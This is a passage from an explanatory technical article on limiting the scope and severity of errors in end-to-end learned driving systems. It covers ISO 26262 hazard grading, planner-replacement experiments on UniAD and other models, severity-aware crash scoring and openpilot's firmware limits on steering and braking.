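# Bounding the scope and severity of errors in end-to-end learned systems

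## End-to-end systems, modular systems and what it means to bound an error

An end-to-end learned system maps raw input, such as camera images, to an action or a decision. Its developers train its parts together, so no engineer specifies the steps in between. A modular system does the same job with separately specified and tested parts joined by defined interfaces. In either kind of system, bounding an error means limiting in advance which mistakes can take effect and how much harm each can do.

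The problem arises in aircraft, robots, radiology and software agents that operate a computer, but driving has an unusually well-developed vocabulary for it and decades of examples. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser range image. In March 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) described end-to-end learning as on its way to becoming a dominant commercial strategy.

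### A stopped car ahead, in two designs

Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead. In the classic modular pipeline, five stages deal with it in turn. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) take measurements. Perception turns these into a box 60 metres ahead, labelled "car", with a speed of zero. Prediction estimates where the box will be over the next several seconds, in this case the same place. The planner chooses a trajectory, meaning a path and speed to follow, that stops behind the box or passes around it. Control converts the trajectory into braking and steering commands.

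Engineers can inspect what passes between modules at each handover. If the vehicle failed to brake, they can check the log to see whether perception passed on a box for the obstacle. They can also run perception alone on labelled recordings of stopped vehicles and count the misses. If the detector misses lorries parked at an angle, they can retrain it without changing the planner. To test prediction, they can compare the forecast path with what the object went on to do. They can test the planner without a camera by feeding it an artificial box at 60 metres and checking whether it plans a stop from every speed. They can test the controller by having it follow a fixed trajectory on a test track. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, add that fixed interfaces let developers update one module without securing the whole system again, provided the new module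 performs to its specification.

In a direct end-to-end design, a network takes the same images and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Its intermediate values are arrays of numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. An engineer can inspect the images and the command, and can probe the numbers, but there is no bounding box whose absence would show that the car went undetected. The network may not have registered the car at all, or it may have registered the car and still followed the speed of the neighbouring lane. An engineer can't tell from the log which happened. The only complete test is of the whole system. The usual fix is more training on stopped cars, but this changes weights that are also used in every other situation, so the old test results no longer strictly apply. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, part of the documentation of an open-source driving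 system, likewise describes single-network driving as hard to debug and validate because it has no explicit description of the scene.

### The range between the two

Most current systems fall between these designs. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a system end-to-end when developers optimise the learned mapping from inputs to driving outputs as a whole, whether or not the system has internal structure.

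Pixels-to-controls networks are at the far end. They include ALVINN and, in 2016, PilotNet, which computed steering from a front camera. One step in, the network outputs a trajectory and a conventional controller tracks it. This difference matters a good deal for safety because a checker can compare a trajectory with the drivable area, the positions of other vehicles and limits on comfort. It can therefore detect that a planned path runs through the stopped car before the vehicle follows it. A raw steering command, such as "two degrees left", is much harder to judge because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the same command has different consequences depending on the state of the vehicle.

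Another type of system has jointly trained parts with readable intermediate outputs. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around the final plan. Autoware's roadmap includes a stage of this type, with an interface between learned perception and learned planning that makes the whole system easier to test. Some developers train a network to draw boxes around objects because this improves its internal features, then remove that output before deployment. Guan and colleagues distinguish such training-only signals from outputs that remain visible while the system runs. Only outputs available at runtime can help a monitor on the road, though they may add delay and need separate calibration.

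Systems built from separate modules are at one end of the spectrum, and many of those modules are neural networks too. Autoware 2.0.0 uses a rule-based stack by default, though many of its perception modules, such as the lidar object detectors, are learned. It offers a learned planner as an option but does not include the jointly trained stage. "Learned" and "end-to-end" are therefore separate properties, and Guan and colleagues frame the useful design question as where to place the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation.

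### What each side pays

An error in one module carries through to the later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision, even though every later stage works correctly on the false description it receives. Information is also lost between modules. A bounding box with a class label does not record that a stopped car has its hazard lights on and a door half open, which a human driver would take into account. And a perception team may improve its detection score in ways that barely affect the plan.

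Joint training removes these interfaces. The error signal at the output flows back to the earliest layers, so the network can keep whatever detail helps it drive. But joint training also removes the places where engineers could check intermediate results, and it introduces other problems. In shortcut learning, a model relies on the vehicle's own speed and route and underuses the cameras. A network trained to imitate people can also learn their traffic violations, such as rolling through stop signs. Once the vehicle drifts from what expert drivers did, it enters situations that are rare in the training data, and its errors compound.

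The advantage of modules also weakens as they become more interdependent. Ullrich and colleagues observe that better driving needs perception, prediction and planning to inform one another in both directions. For example, how fast to pass a school bus depends on what children are likely to do, which depends on the time of day. Checking such modules one at a time is of limited use, because every value passed between them may be permissible while their circular dependence on one another still produces bad behaviour. All of these arguments are based on how the systems are designed, so they can show what can go wrong, but only data from actual crashes can show how often each failure happens.

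### Decision scope and severity

Decision scope and severity describe what an error can do. Decision scope is the set of situations and actions for which the learned part determines the final output. A network that makes small steering corrections on motorways has a narrower scope than one that sets every speed and steering angle in a city. Severity is how much harm an error does if it occurs, regardless of how often it occurs.

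A low average error rate does not bound the scope or severity of errors. A system that meets 10,000 stopped vehicles in testing and brakes for all but 10 has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If 20 of those vehicles were fire engines parked across part of the lane, and all 10 misses were among them, the system fails half the time in the one situation where crews are standing in the road. The average also gives a late, uncomfortable stop the same weight as a collision at 110 km/h. Nor does it show how much authority the system has over the controls. A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time may still be able to command full steering lock when it is wrong.

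Aggregate measures can hide similar problems in other fields. In computer caching, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a total error may not show whether the errors fall on the items that programs request most. In driving, Guan and colleagues cite the Fail2Drive benchmark, on which strong models can degrade sharply when testers shift the conditions, a weakness that the aggregate score hides.

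The direction of an error also matters, because a limit that helps with errors in one direction can make errors in the other worse. The system can fail to brake for the stopped car (an error of omission), or it can brake hard for a car that isn't there or swerve into the next lane (errors of commission).

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Automotive engineers grade hazards under ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the safety of vehicle electronics. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied it to automated steering for the US road-safety regulator. The grade combines three classes:

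- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate) and S2 (severe, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or death). One method in the standard assigns S3 when the probability of injuries in the top two levels of a standard medical scale exceeds 10 per cent.
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) through very low, low and medium probability to E4 (high). It describes how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It is not the failure rate, which does not enter the grade at all.
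- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The people who might avert the harm include the driver, passengers and anyone near the vehicle.

The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the function. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, but when all three classes are 1 or above, the level depends only on the sum of their numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A.

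If unintended steering at between 40 and 100 km/h on an undivided highway causes a crash, it is likely to be a head-on collision, so the severity is S3. Vehicles spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, so the exposure is E4. A driver who has ceded the steering may not respond in time, so the controllability is C3. The ratings sum to 10, which gives the hazard ASIL D, the strictest level. If the designers cap the steering force so low that any ordinary driver can hold the lane against it, the severity and exposure stay the same, but the hazard becomes simply controllable, C1. The sum falls to 8, which gives ASIL B.

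The cap has drawbacks. If the safety case relies on it, the strict requirement moves to the cap's hardware and software, which must hold whatever the network outputs. A cap set too low also prevents the car from steering round a sharp bend, which replaces an error of commission with one of omission. The change from C3 to C1 assumes a driver with hands near the wheel. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others that suggest attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. They assign C3 throughout to vehicles that need no driver, so a cap that relies on human correction does not lower the rating for those vehicles. Their ratings also depend on the direction of the error. Without credit for any such cap, excessive steering is ASIL D at every level of automation, while insufficient steering is only ASIL B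 if the driver is engaged.

The grading assumes that the function is safe when it works as intended. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) that contains the grading does not cover nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), adds harm that occurs without a malfunction, when the system runs as built but its specification or capability is inadequate for the situation. An example is a network that drives into a fire engine because its training data contained none.

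### Five places to put a bound

Designers can limit an error at five points.

- In the architecture, they can keep readable interfaces, or give the learned part only some of the decisions. A learned planner that receives tracked objects from a separate perception system cannot cause a missed detection, though it can still respond badly to a correct one.
- At the output, they can fix limits on the commands, or add a safety filter that changes a proposed action as little as possible so that it meets a safety condition. To decide how much authority a lane-keeping function should have, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers already know how to correct.
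- During operation, a runtime monitor can judge whether the input, state or output deserves trust. Autoware's roadmap includes a "safety guardian" that compares the learned trajectory with separate lidar and radar perception. Release 2.0.0 does not contain it. Separate sensors matter because a monitor that reads the same camera can miss the same car, a common-cause failure.
- A fallback takes over when the learned part is stopped or distrusted. It may be a simpler controller, a safe stop or a person. Becker and colleagues distinguish fail-safe designs, which detect a fault and move to a safe state, from fail-operational ones, which keep working after a first fault, often by having three computers vote. Voting catches a broken computer. Three copies of one network, given the same images, will agree on the same mistake.
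- Through the permitted domain and authority, an operator can restrict the roads, weather and speeds in which the system may run (its operational design domain) and the actions it may take without a person. This can lower exposure, and a speed limit can lower severity directly.

### Guarantees and safeguards

Any of these measures may be a proved guarantee or an operational safeguard that usually works. The difference is easiest to see in an example outside driving. Zhao and colleagues survey algorithms that use predictions that may be wrong but still have proved guarantees. Their running example is ski rental. Suppose skis cost 1 a day to rent and 10 to buy, and the length of the season is unknown. One rule is to buy at the start of day 5 if the season is forecast to last ten days or more, and otherwise to rent until the start of day 20 and buy then.

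If a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays 14 (four days' rent plus the purchase) where hindsight would pay 10. The forecast can also be badly wrong. The season may end on day 5, just after the purchase, which costs 14 against 5. Or a season forecast as short may run past day 20, which costs 29 against 10. No case is worse than that last one, so the skier never pays more than 2.9 times the best possible cost. In general form, such a guarantee is a statement that

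cost(*I*, *ŷ*) ≤ *r* · OPT(*I*) for every instance *I* and every prediction *ŷ*,

where OPT is the cost with perfect hindsight and *r* does not depend on how wrong the prediction is. The forecaster's error rate appears nowhere in it. The protection has a price, too: a rule that ignores forecasts altogether can hold the worst case to 2, and the skier accepts 2.9 in exchange for doing better when the forecast is good.

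Most safeguards in deployed systems have no such statement behind them. Fallbacks and restricted sets of actions resemble the constructions in these proofs, but Zhao and colleagues treat the resemblance as only an analogy until someone supplies the reduction. They also warn that guarantees for individual components do not by themselves amount to a guarantee for the system. A monitor that catches 95 of every 100 missed obstacles would prevent many crashes, but the worst crash it lets through would be as bad as before. For the steering cap, by contrast, an engineer can prove that no network output pushes the commanded force past the limit. That proof covers only the command, and whether the car stays in its lane still depends on the road, the speed and the driver.

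## Replacing the learned planner in a driving model: where the crashes come from

It is often impossible to tell from an end-to-end car's log whether a crash began in perception or in planning. UniAD's parts are trained jointly but remain readable, so an experimenter can trace some crashes by keeping its perception, replacing its planner and seeing which crashes disappear. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this in simulation with sixteen hand-written planners. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower.

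### The swap

Look used the published UniAD network with its weights frozen. In every planning cycle, UniAD's own planner returns six waypoints half a second apart, and a controller steers the car along them. The replacement planners sent waypoints in the same format to the same controller. They worked from UniAD's outputs: the vehicles it was tracking, forecasts of their motion over six seconds, the predicted drivable area, the car's own motion and a navigation command (left, right or straight). They had no detailed map and no access to the true position of anything. UniAD's own planner combines a network with a final optimiser that pushes the waypoints away from space that other vehicles are likely to occupy, and Look left that optimiser in.

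Each replacement planner combines one of four ways to choose a path with one of four ways to choose the motion along it. The simplest path follows a reference line along the predicted road and ignores obstacles. A\* searches a half-metre grid for the best-scoring route around blocked cells. Hybrid A\* searches only arcs a car can steer and checks the car's whole footprint against obstacles. RRT\* grows a tree of random samples, biased towards the reference line.

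To plan the motion, a lattice planner generates many candidate curves and picks the lowest-cost one that avoids a collision. An optimiser adjusts steering and acceleration in a simple vehicle model over three seconds, starting from several guesses. An *s–t* search keeps the path fixed and looks for a speed profile that avoids other vehicles' forecast positions. The dynamic window method tries the arcs the car could reach within the next half-second. Look tuned the cost weights on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, and used them unchanged in the simulator.

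The simulator, HUGSIM, reconstructs real drives in 3D, renders what the cameras would show from wherever the test car has got to, and inserts other cars. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the breakdown of its 436 scenarios: 80 easy ones with no inserted car, 157 medium ones that typically have one car at constant speed, 96 hard ones with more obstruction, and 103 extreme ones in which attacking cars try to intercept the test car. A run ends at the first collision, when the car leaves or completes the route, or after about 100 seconds. *HUGSIM* (2024) defines the driving score, which with the weights in current use is

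HD-Score = *R* × average over time of [NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·COM) / 7].

The factor *R* is the share of the route completed. Without it, a parked car would score well. NC (no collision) and DAC (staying on the drivable area) are multipliers, so a failure on either sets that moment's score to zero. TTC rewards keeping a safe time to collision, and COM rewards comfort.

### Results by type of encounter

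On a scale of 0 to 100, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. The best replacement, a hybrid A\* path with the optimiser, scored 41.8, and RRT\* with the same optimiser scored 41.0. That optimiser scored only 33.8 on a plain A\* path, so the combination matters a lot. The worst replacement, A\* with the *s–t* search, scored 26.2, largely because the search barely accelerated and covered little of the route. Of the sixteen replacements, nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. Six of the gains and two of the losses exceed two standard errors, so the other eight replacements are hard to tell apart from the learned planner. All sixteen collided less often per step driven than the learned planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route.

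For the best replacement, Look broke the result down by what the inserted car was doing:

| Inserted car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
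| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the test car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

The gains are largest where the textbook method has an explicit step for the problem. A standing car usually becomes a blocked area on the search grid, so the path goes round it. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the replacement hit it in 13. For an oncoming car, the optimiser compares the two vehicles' positions at each future moment and has the driven car make room or wait.

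When another car steers at the test car, checking the replacement planner's plan against UniAD's forecasts doesn't help, because the forecasts don't anticipate the turn. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that can occur when a monitor shares a camera with the system it checks. The outcome then depends on timing. In the cases where the replacement did worst relative to UniAD's planner, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed by the time the other car arrived.

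Hand-written planners do not outscore every learned system overall. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, trained a network to predict the features of future camera frames together with the car's trajectory. On the same 436 scenarios, it scored 44.9 by Look's averaging, ahead of the best textbook planner. Its lead comes from the easy and medium scenarios. On the hard ones it scored 30.6 against the textbook planner's 34.8, and on the extreme ones the two were almost level, at 13.6 and 13.0. So the weakness Look found belongs to UniAD's planner and perhaps to others trained like it.

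In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour in nuPlan, a simulator that gives planners the map and the true positions of other vehicles. Many scenarios that the field had labelled hard needed only a lane change, which an older rule-based planner could not make. They argue that ambiguous right-of-way is a different kind of difficulty and use a language-based planner for it.

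### How many crashes the swap explains

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them (17 per cent), the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so those crashes can be attributed to the learned planner, which missed an available safe plan. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Those crashes could come from poor detections, poor forecasts or two poor planners, and the experiment does not show which. Running the planners on the simulator's true vehicle positions would have helped to separate these causes, but Look did not do this. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor finished the route.

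Even the 31 are less certain than they look. *VLG-Drive* (2026) found that repeated HUGSIM runs of one scenario differ, because small variations in GPU arithmetic shift the first plan by a few centimetres and the simulation amplifies the difference. The score of a single episode had a standard deviation of 12 points on the same GPU model, but the average over many scenarios hardly changed. Look's overall gain of 9.7 points is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about a single crash.

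Slower driving alone does not explain the textbook planner's gain. The textbook planner does start more slowly, at 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s for the learned planner. If that explained the gain, the gain would be larger where the textbook planner was much slower, but it was only 4.0 points in those 133 scenarios and 14.6 points in the 110 where the speeds nearly matched.

The scoring rule is a bigger concern because HUGSIM ignores the direction of travel, so a planner can swerve into the oncoming lane without penalty. nuPlan penalises driving in the oncoming lane. In its tests, paths found by search cut corners through that lane, and the planner that did best on HUGSIM scored 81.6, while a plain lattice on the mapped route scored 90.0. Some of the gain against standing cars might disappear under a stricter rule. HUGSIM also inserts only cars, and Look tested the perception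 of only one end-to-end model.

UniAD was convenient for this experiment because it outputs a list of vehicles that another planner can read. A network that maps pixels directly to controls has no such list, so nobody can replace its planner in the same way, and its crashes may have a different mix of causes.

### Detected but hit

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) had already found signs of the same weakness. They built a simulator in which the test car will hit another car in about four seconds unless it acts. The other car is stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. Without its final optimiser, UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 87.8 per cent of runs. They also wrote a simple rule that keeps the current speed and brakes if UniAD detects an object within two metres either side of the test car's centreline and less than two seconds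 ahead. That rule hit the stationary car in 9.6 per cent of runs, but it crashed every time in the frontal and side scenarios, where braking for whatever is straight ahead is not enough.

UniAD's own optimiser, a safeguard against failing to avoid obstacles, cut the rate of collisions with standing cars to 34.8 per cent, but it sometimes made things worse. It moves each waypoint separately, and in some runs it pushed them to the wrong side of the obstacle, so the car steered into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

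Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, tried to measure how often detection is at fault. The team, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, examined every NeuroNCAP run of DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates several candidate trajectories and follows the one it ranks highest. They counted the other car as detected if the model's own detections had a recall of at least 0.5 for it (picked it up at least half the time) at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The runs divide as follows:

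| Share of all runs | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Other car detected | 27.8% | 65.3% |
| Other car missed | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive crashed in 29.0 per cent of runs. It had detected the car it hit in 95.9 per cent of those crashes (27.8 of the 29.0 percentage points). The figure for SparseDrive, a second planner, is 95.8 per cent. The cut-off of one half for counting a car as detected is arbitrary, but moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 only lowers DiffusionDrive's figure from 97.8 to 89.3 per cent. The pattern is clearest in the side-collision runs, where DiffusionDrive crashed half the time even though it always detected the other car.

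However, "detected" means only that the network placed a box on the other car, not that it forecast the car's motion correctly. A crash in which the forecast was wrong, like those in Look's steering attacks, would count here as a planning failure. The 95.9 per cent is best read as the share of crashes in which something went wrong after detection. Look's 17 per cent comes from a stricter test, which requires that another planner avoided a crash when given the same perception output. The two studies also used different models and simulators, so the figures aren't lower and upper bounds on the same quantity.

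*FlowR2A* (2026) describes a planner that samples 60 candidate trajectories per scene. In one collision, the perception system missed a vehicle that came into view only partway through the planned movement. In another failure, the planner's ranking component ranked an unsafe trajectory too highly, although most of the candidates may have been sound.

### Training on fifty generated scenes

If the fault lies in planning, retraining only the planner should reduce the crashes. Seyam and colleagues also tested this. They copied DiffusionDrive's planning layers and attached a small adapter that supplies true vehicle positions in place of camera images. This let them calculate how a change in another car's steering or acceleration would alter the planned path, and use that to search for drivable manoeuvres that end in a collision. The camera-based planner would have needed newly rendered video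 at every step of the search.

For each attack, a geometric solver searched for an escape trajectory that cleared the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. It rejected the 15 per cent of attacks that had no such escape. The team then rendered 50 scenes as video and trained the planner to follow the escapes, keeping the perception layers frozen. The team repeated these scenes until they made up about 13.6 per cent of the training samples. The rest were ordinary driving.

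DiffusionDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent. (The starting figure is higher than the 29.0 per cent above because it weights the scenario types differently.) SparseDrive's rate, with 50 scenes of its own, fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. Perception did not change, so the improvement must have come from the planner. This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the count of detected cars. Ordinary driving changed little, with DiffusionDrive's collision rate on recorded nuScenes drives going from 0.079 to 0.071 per cent.

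The repair is narrow, however. Fifty scripted scenes with standing and oncoming cars lowered DiffusionDrive's crash rate only to 34.3 per cent, and the scenes made for SparseDrive lowered it to 30.8. A developer would apparently have to generate new scenes for each planner, although two planners are weak evidence for this. Every scene has a single attacker and no pedestrians or cyclists. About one test run in five still ended in a crash after the repair, and DiffusionDrive's final crash rate varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs.

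### Why a planner fails to react

Seyam and colleagues attribute the crashes to the training data. They cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 per cent of driving time, or under 18 minutes in 1,000 hours. A planner that learns by matching human drivers gets almost all of its error signal from the rest of that time, so one that never swerved or braked hard would score only slightly worse in training. The effect of adding so few scenes fits this explanation.

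The network can also learn a shortcut from the data. Human driving is smooth, so the car's speed and steering over the last half-second are a good guide to the next half-second. A network can reach a low training error by continuing the present motion, with little use of the cameras. This works until something ahead requires the car to change its motion. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, point to "blind" networks that take no sensor images and still beat leading systems on trajectory error in nuScenes. In Look's comparison, one such network had an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 metres for UniAD.

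Newer designs have the same problem. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested reasoning models that combine vision, language and driving actions. Each hazard scene was paired with one that was identical except that it lacked the obstacle, so any difference in the plan had to come from the obstacle. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1 per cent of scenes at sites the model had seen and 65.0 per cent at new ones. The failure got worse when the car replanned repeatedly on its approach.

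Small errors also compound once a car acts on its own plans. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the recordings starting from positions that expert drivers reached, while the planner must continue from positions that its own mistakes lead to. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the next image is slightly unlike those in training, so the next plan is slightly worse and the drift grows. Experts seldom drift like this, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. One remedy is to perturb the recorded position and train the planner to return to the expert's path. Seyam and colleagues tried a version of this, which lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate only from 37.5 to 34.7 per cent. That suggests that, in these scenarios at least, drift contributes less to the crashes than the lack of dangerous encounters in the recordings.

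### What open-loop scores miss

An open-loop test feeds the planner a recorded drive and measures how far its plan is from the path the human took. Because the car never follows the plan, the next image always comes from the human's position, and errors can't accumulate. A closed-loop test executes the plan and renders the next images from the resulting state, as *MORE* (2026) describes for HUGSIM.

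Open-loop scores also reward copying the present motion, which the blind networks exploit. The recorded drives were nearly always safe, and *BADAS-3.0* (2026) points out that comparison with a safe path cannot show whether a planner would avoid a collision already under way.

On the 14 recorded sequences that NeuroNCAP uses, UniAD's plans had a collision rate of 0.21 per cent at three seconds ahead. In closed-loop scenarios built from the same sequences, it crashed in 68.7 per cent of runs, even with its optimiser. The scenarios are also far more dangerous than the recordings, so the switch to closed-loop testing may not explain the whole increase.

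In a cleaner comparison, Seyam and colleagues retrained one version of DiffusionDrive on hostile scenes in the style of Challenger, an open-loop benchmark. The retrained version's collision rate on Challenger fell from 1.67 to 0.63 per cent, the lowest of any version, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8 per cent, no better than before.

Open-loop rankings can depend on how a benchmark represents the car's shape. The planner in Look that stayed closest to the human path collided in 0.14 per cent of cases under a test that uses the car's true outline, against 0.53 per cent for UniAD's planner. Under an older test with a coarser box, the Look planner collided more often than UniAD's, in 0.75 per cent of cases against 0.28. The same Look planner scored 34.9 in closed loop, while a planner with a larger open-loop error scored 41.8.

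### Grading severity

A collision rate counts a scraped bumper and a full-speed impact as one crash each. HUGSIM's score has the same defect, since any collision ends the run and impact speed does not enter the formula. NeuroNCAP does grade the impact. Its score for a run is

- 5 if there is no collision, and
- 4 × max(0, 1 − *v*ᵢ / *v*ᵣ) if there is one,

where *v*ᵢ is the speed of the two vehicles relative to each other at impact, and *v*ᵣ is what that speed would have been if the test car had done nothing. Suppose *v*ᵣ is 50 km/h. A car that brakes enough to hit at 25 km/h scores 2, one that hits at 10 km/h scores 3.2, and one that does not react scores 0.

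A score that accounts for impact speed can reverse a judgement based on collision rates. In the head-on scenarios, the simple braking rule crashed in every run and UniAD's planner without its optimiser crashed in 98.4 per cent, so the learned planner looks slightly better. But the rule scored 1.80, which corresponds to a reduction of about 45 per cent in impact speed, while the learned planner scored 0.10 and hardly slowed at all.

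The score is still a crude guide to harm. It falls linearly with impact speed, although impact energy rises with the square of speed, and it does not estimate injuries as the S0 to S3 classes of ISO 26262 do. It also covers only collisions with rigid objects, because the renderer cannot handle pedestrians, and it does not penalize braking when nothing is there. *BADAS-3.0* covers this last kind of error by pairing each of its collision and near-miss scenes with a matched scene and reporting a false-positive rate alongside the pass rate.

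Sural and Rajkumar instead count the worst outcomes. They use NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories and gives zero to any that collides, leaves the road or goes in the wrong direction of travel. They call every zero a catastrophic failure. On 12,146 test scenes, DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 out of 100 but scored zero on 653 of them, or 5.4 per cent.

DriveSafer, the modified version, adds training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. When it runs, it also generates variants of its preferred trajectory, with changes of 5 per cent in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the second- and third-ranked plans, scores all of these against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and follows the safest. The number of zero scores fell by 48 per cent, from 653 to 340, but the average score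 largely hides this improvement because it rose by only 2.2 points.

Nearly all of the benefit came from staying on the road. Off-road failures dropped from 448 to 154, but the collision sub-score barely moved, from 98.2 to 98.3. This is probably because the map gives DriveSafer reliable information about where the road ends, while it still relies on a learned forecast of where other vehicles will be. The method also needs the car's position to within a fraction of a lane. Other traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the car, so these results cannot show how DriveSafer would perform around drivers who do.

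## Driver assistance that relies on a human: openpilot and Tesla Full Self-Driving

Driver-assistance systems rely on a person to take over when the planner fails, which nobody could do in the simulations above. In this arrangement, known as Level 2 automation, the car steers and sets its own speed while the driver watches the road, ready to correct it. Safety then depends on how much harm an error can do before the driver responds, and on whether the driver is paying attention.

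Both openpilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are driver-assistance systems that rely on a human. comma.ai develops openpilot as open-source software for ordinary cars and publishes the software's limits, so anyone can work out what they allow. Much of the public evidence about FSD comes from crash reports and federal investigations.

### The gate between the network and the car

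In openpilot, a learned model determines how the car should steer and how fast it should go. Before reaching the car, its commands pass through firmware written in C on a separate microcontroller, the panda, which connects to the network that the car's own controllers use to exchange messages.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older post on comma.ai's blog, describes a variable in this firmware called "controls_allowed". Switching on cruise control sets it to true, and cancelling cruise control sets it to false. While it is false, the panda passes on no control messages, whatever the network outputs. Pressing the brake must set it to false immediately. comma.ai's current documentation, *Safety*, still requires that the driver always be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button.

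comma.ai's other main requirement is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. So even while the variable is true, the firmware checks the size of each command. On a car that accepts steering torque, it limits both the torque and how fast the torque may change. Suppose the cap is 100 units and the torque may grow by 2 units per message, with 100 messages a second. The firmware would block a jump straight to 100, and the fastest sequence it lets through would take half a second to get there. The real numbers differ between cars because their steering systems differ. Upstream openpilot also uses only the message types that manufacturers designed for their own driver assistance, so the limits built into the car apply as well.

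Like the ski-rental bound, these checks hold no matter how wrong the network is. So comma.ai invites users to change the model, the sensors or the tuning, as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. If someone publishes a modified version (a fork) that changes the safety code, it must keep the full set of safety tests and pass all of them, and comma.ai bans users of non-compliant forks from its servers. Before each release, the company also runs tests in simulation, on the hardware and in vehicles.

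### One metre in 0.9 seconds

comma.ai takes its limits from two ISO standards, one for lane keeping and one for adaptive cruise control. It summarises the sideways limit as 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 metre. If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant from the start, the distance after time *t* is ½*at*², so

*a* = 2 × 1 m / (0.9 s)² ≈ 2.5 m/s²,

or about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

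A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of room on each side. If the network suddenly commands the sharpest steering the limit allows, the wheels reach the lane line after about 0.85 seconds. Becker and colleagues cite a steering response time of 0.7 seconds for disengaged drivers who get a warning. If the driver starts to correct after 0.7 seconds, the car is by then 0.6 metres off centre and moving sideways at 1.7 m/s. If the driver steers back equally hard, stopping the sideways motion takes another 0.7 seconds and another 0.6 metres, so the car ends up about 0.3 metres over the line. To stay in the lane, the driver would have to react within about 0.6 seconds or steer back harder than openpilot steered away.

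The limit gives an attentive driver a fair chance of containing the error, but it doesn't cap how far the car eventually moves. After two seconds without a response, the car has moved almost 5 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane. The limit gives no practical protection to a driver who needs 10 seconds to return attention to the road.

The limit also restricts ordinary driving. A car at 108 km/h that can accelerate sideways at only 2.5 m/s² can't follow a bend with a radius below about 365 metres. On a tighter bend, the car has to slow down first or the driver has to take over.

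### Why doing nothing is not always safe

Limits on commands restrain errors of commission, but they can't make the network send a command it has omitted. Suppose the network does not register a stopped car 60 metres ahead. It sends no braking command, so there is nothing for the limits to restrict. At 108 km/h, the stopped car is two seconds away. A hard stop at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, which leaves the driver about an eighth of a second to begin braking. If the stopped car were 100 metres ahead, the driver would have about a second and a half.

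A cap on braking can make this kind of error worse. In 2018, comma.ai limited openpilot's deceleration to 3.5 m/s², which protects against violent braking for a car that isn't there. At that rate, a stop from 108 km/h takes about 129 metres. Even if the network detected the stopped car at 100 metres, the vehicle would still hit it unless the driver braked harder.

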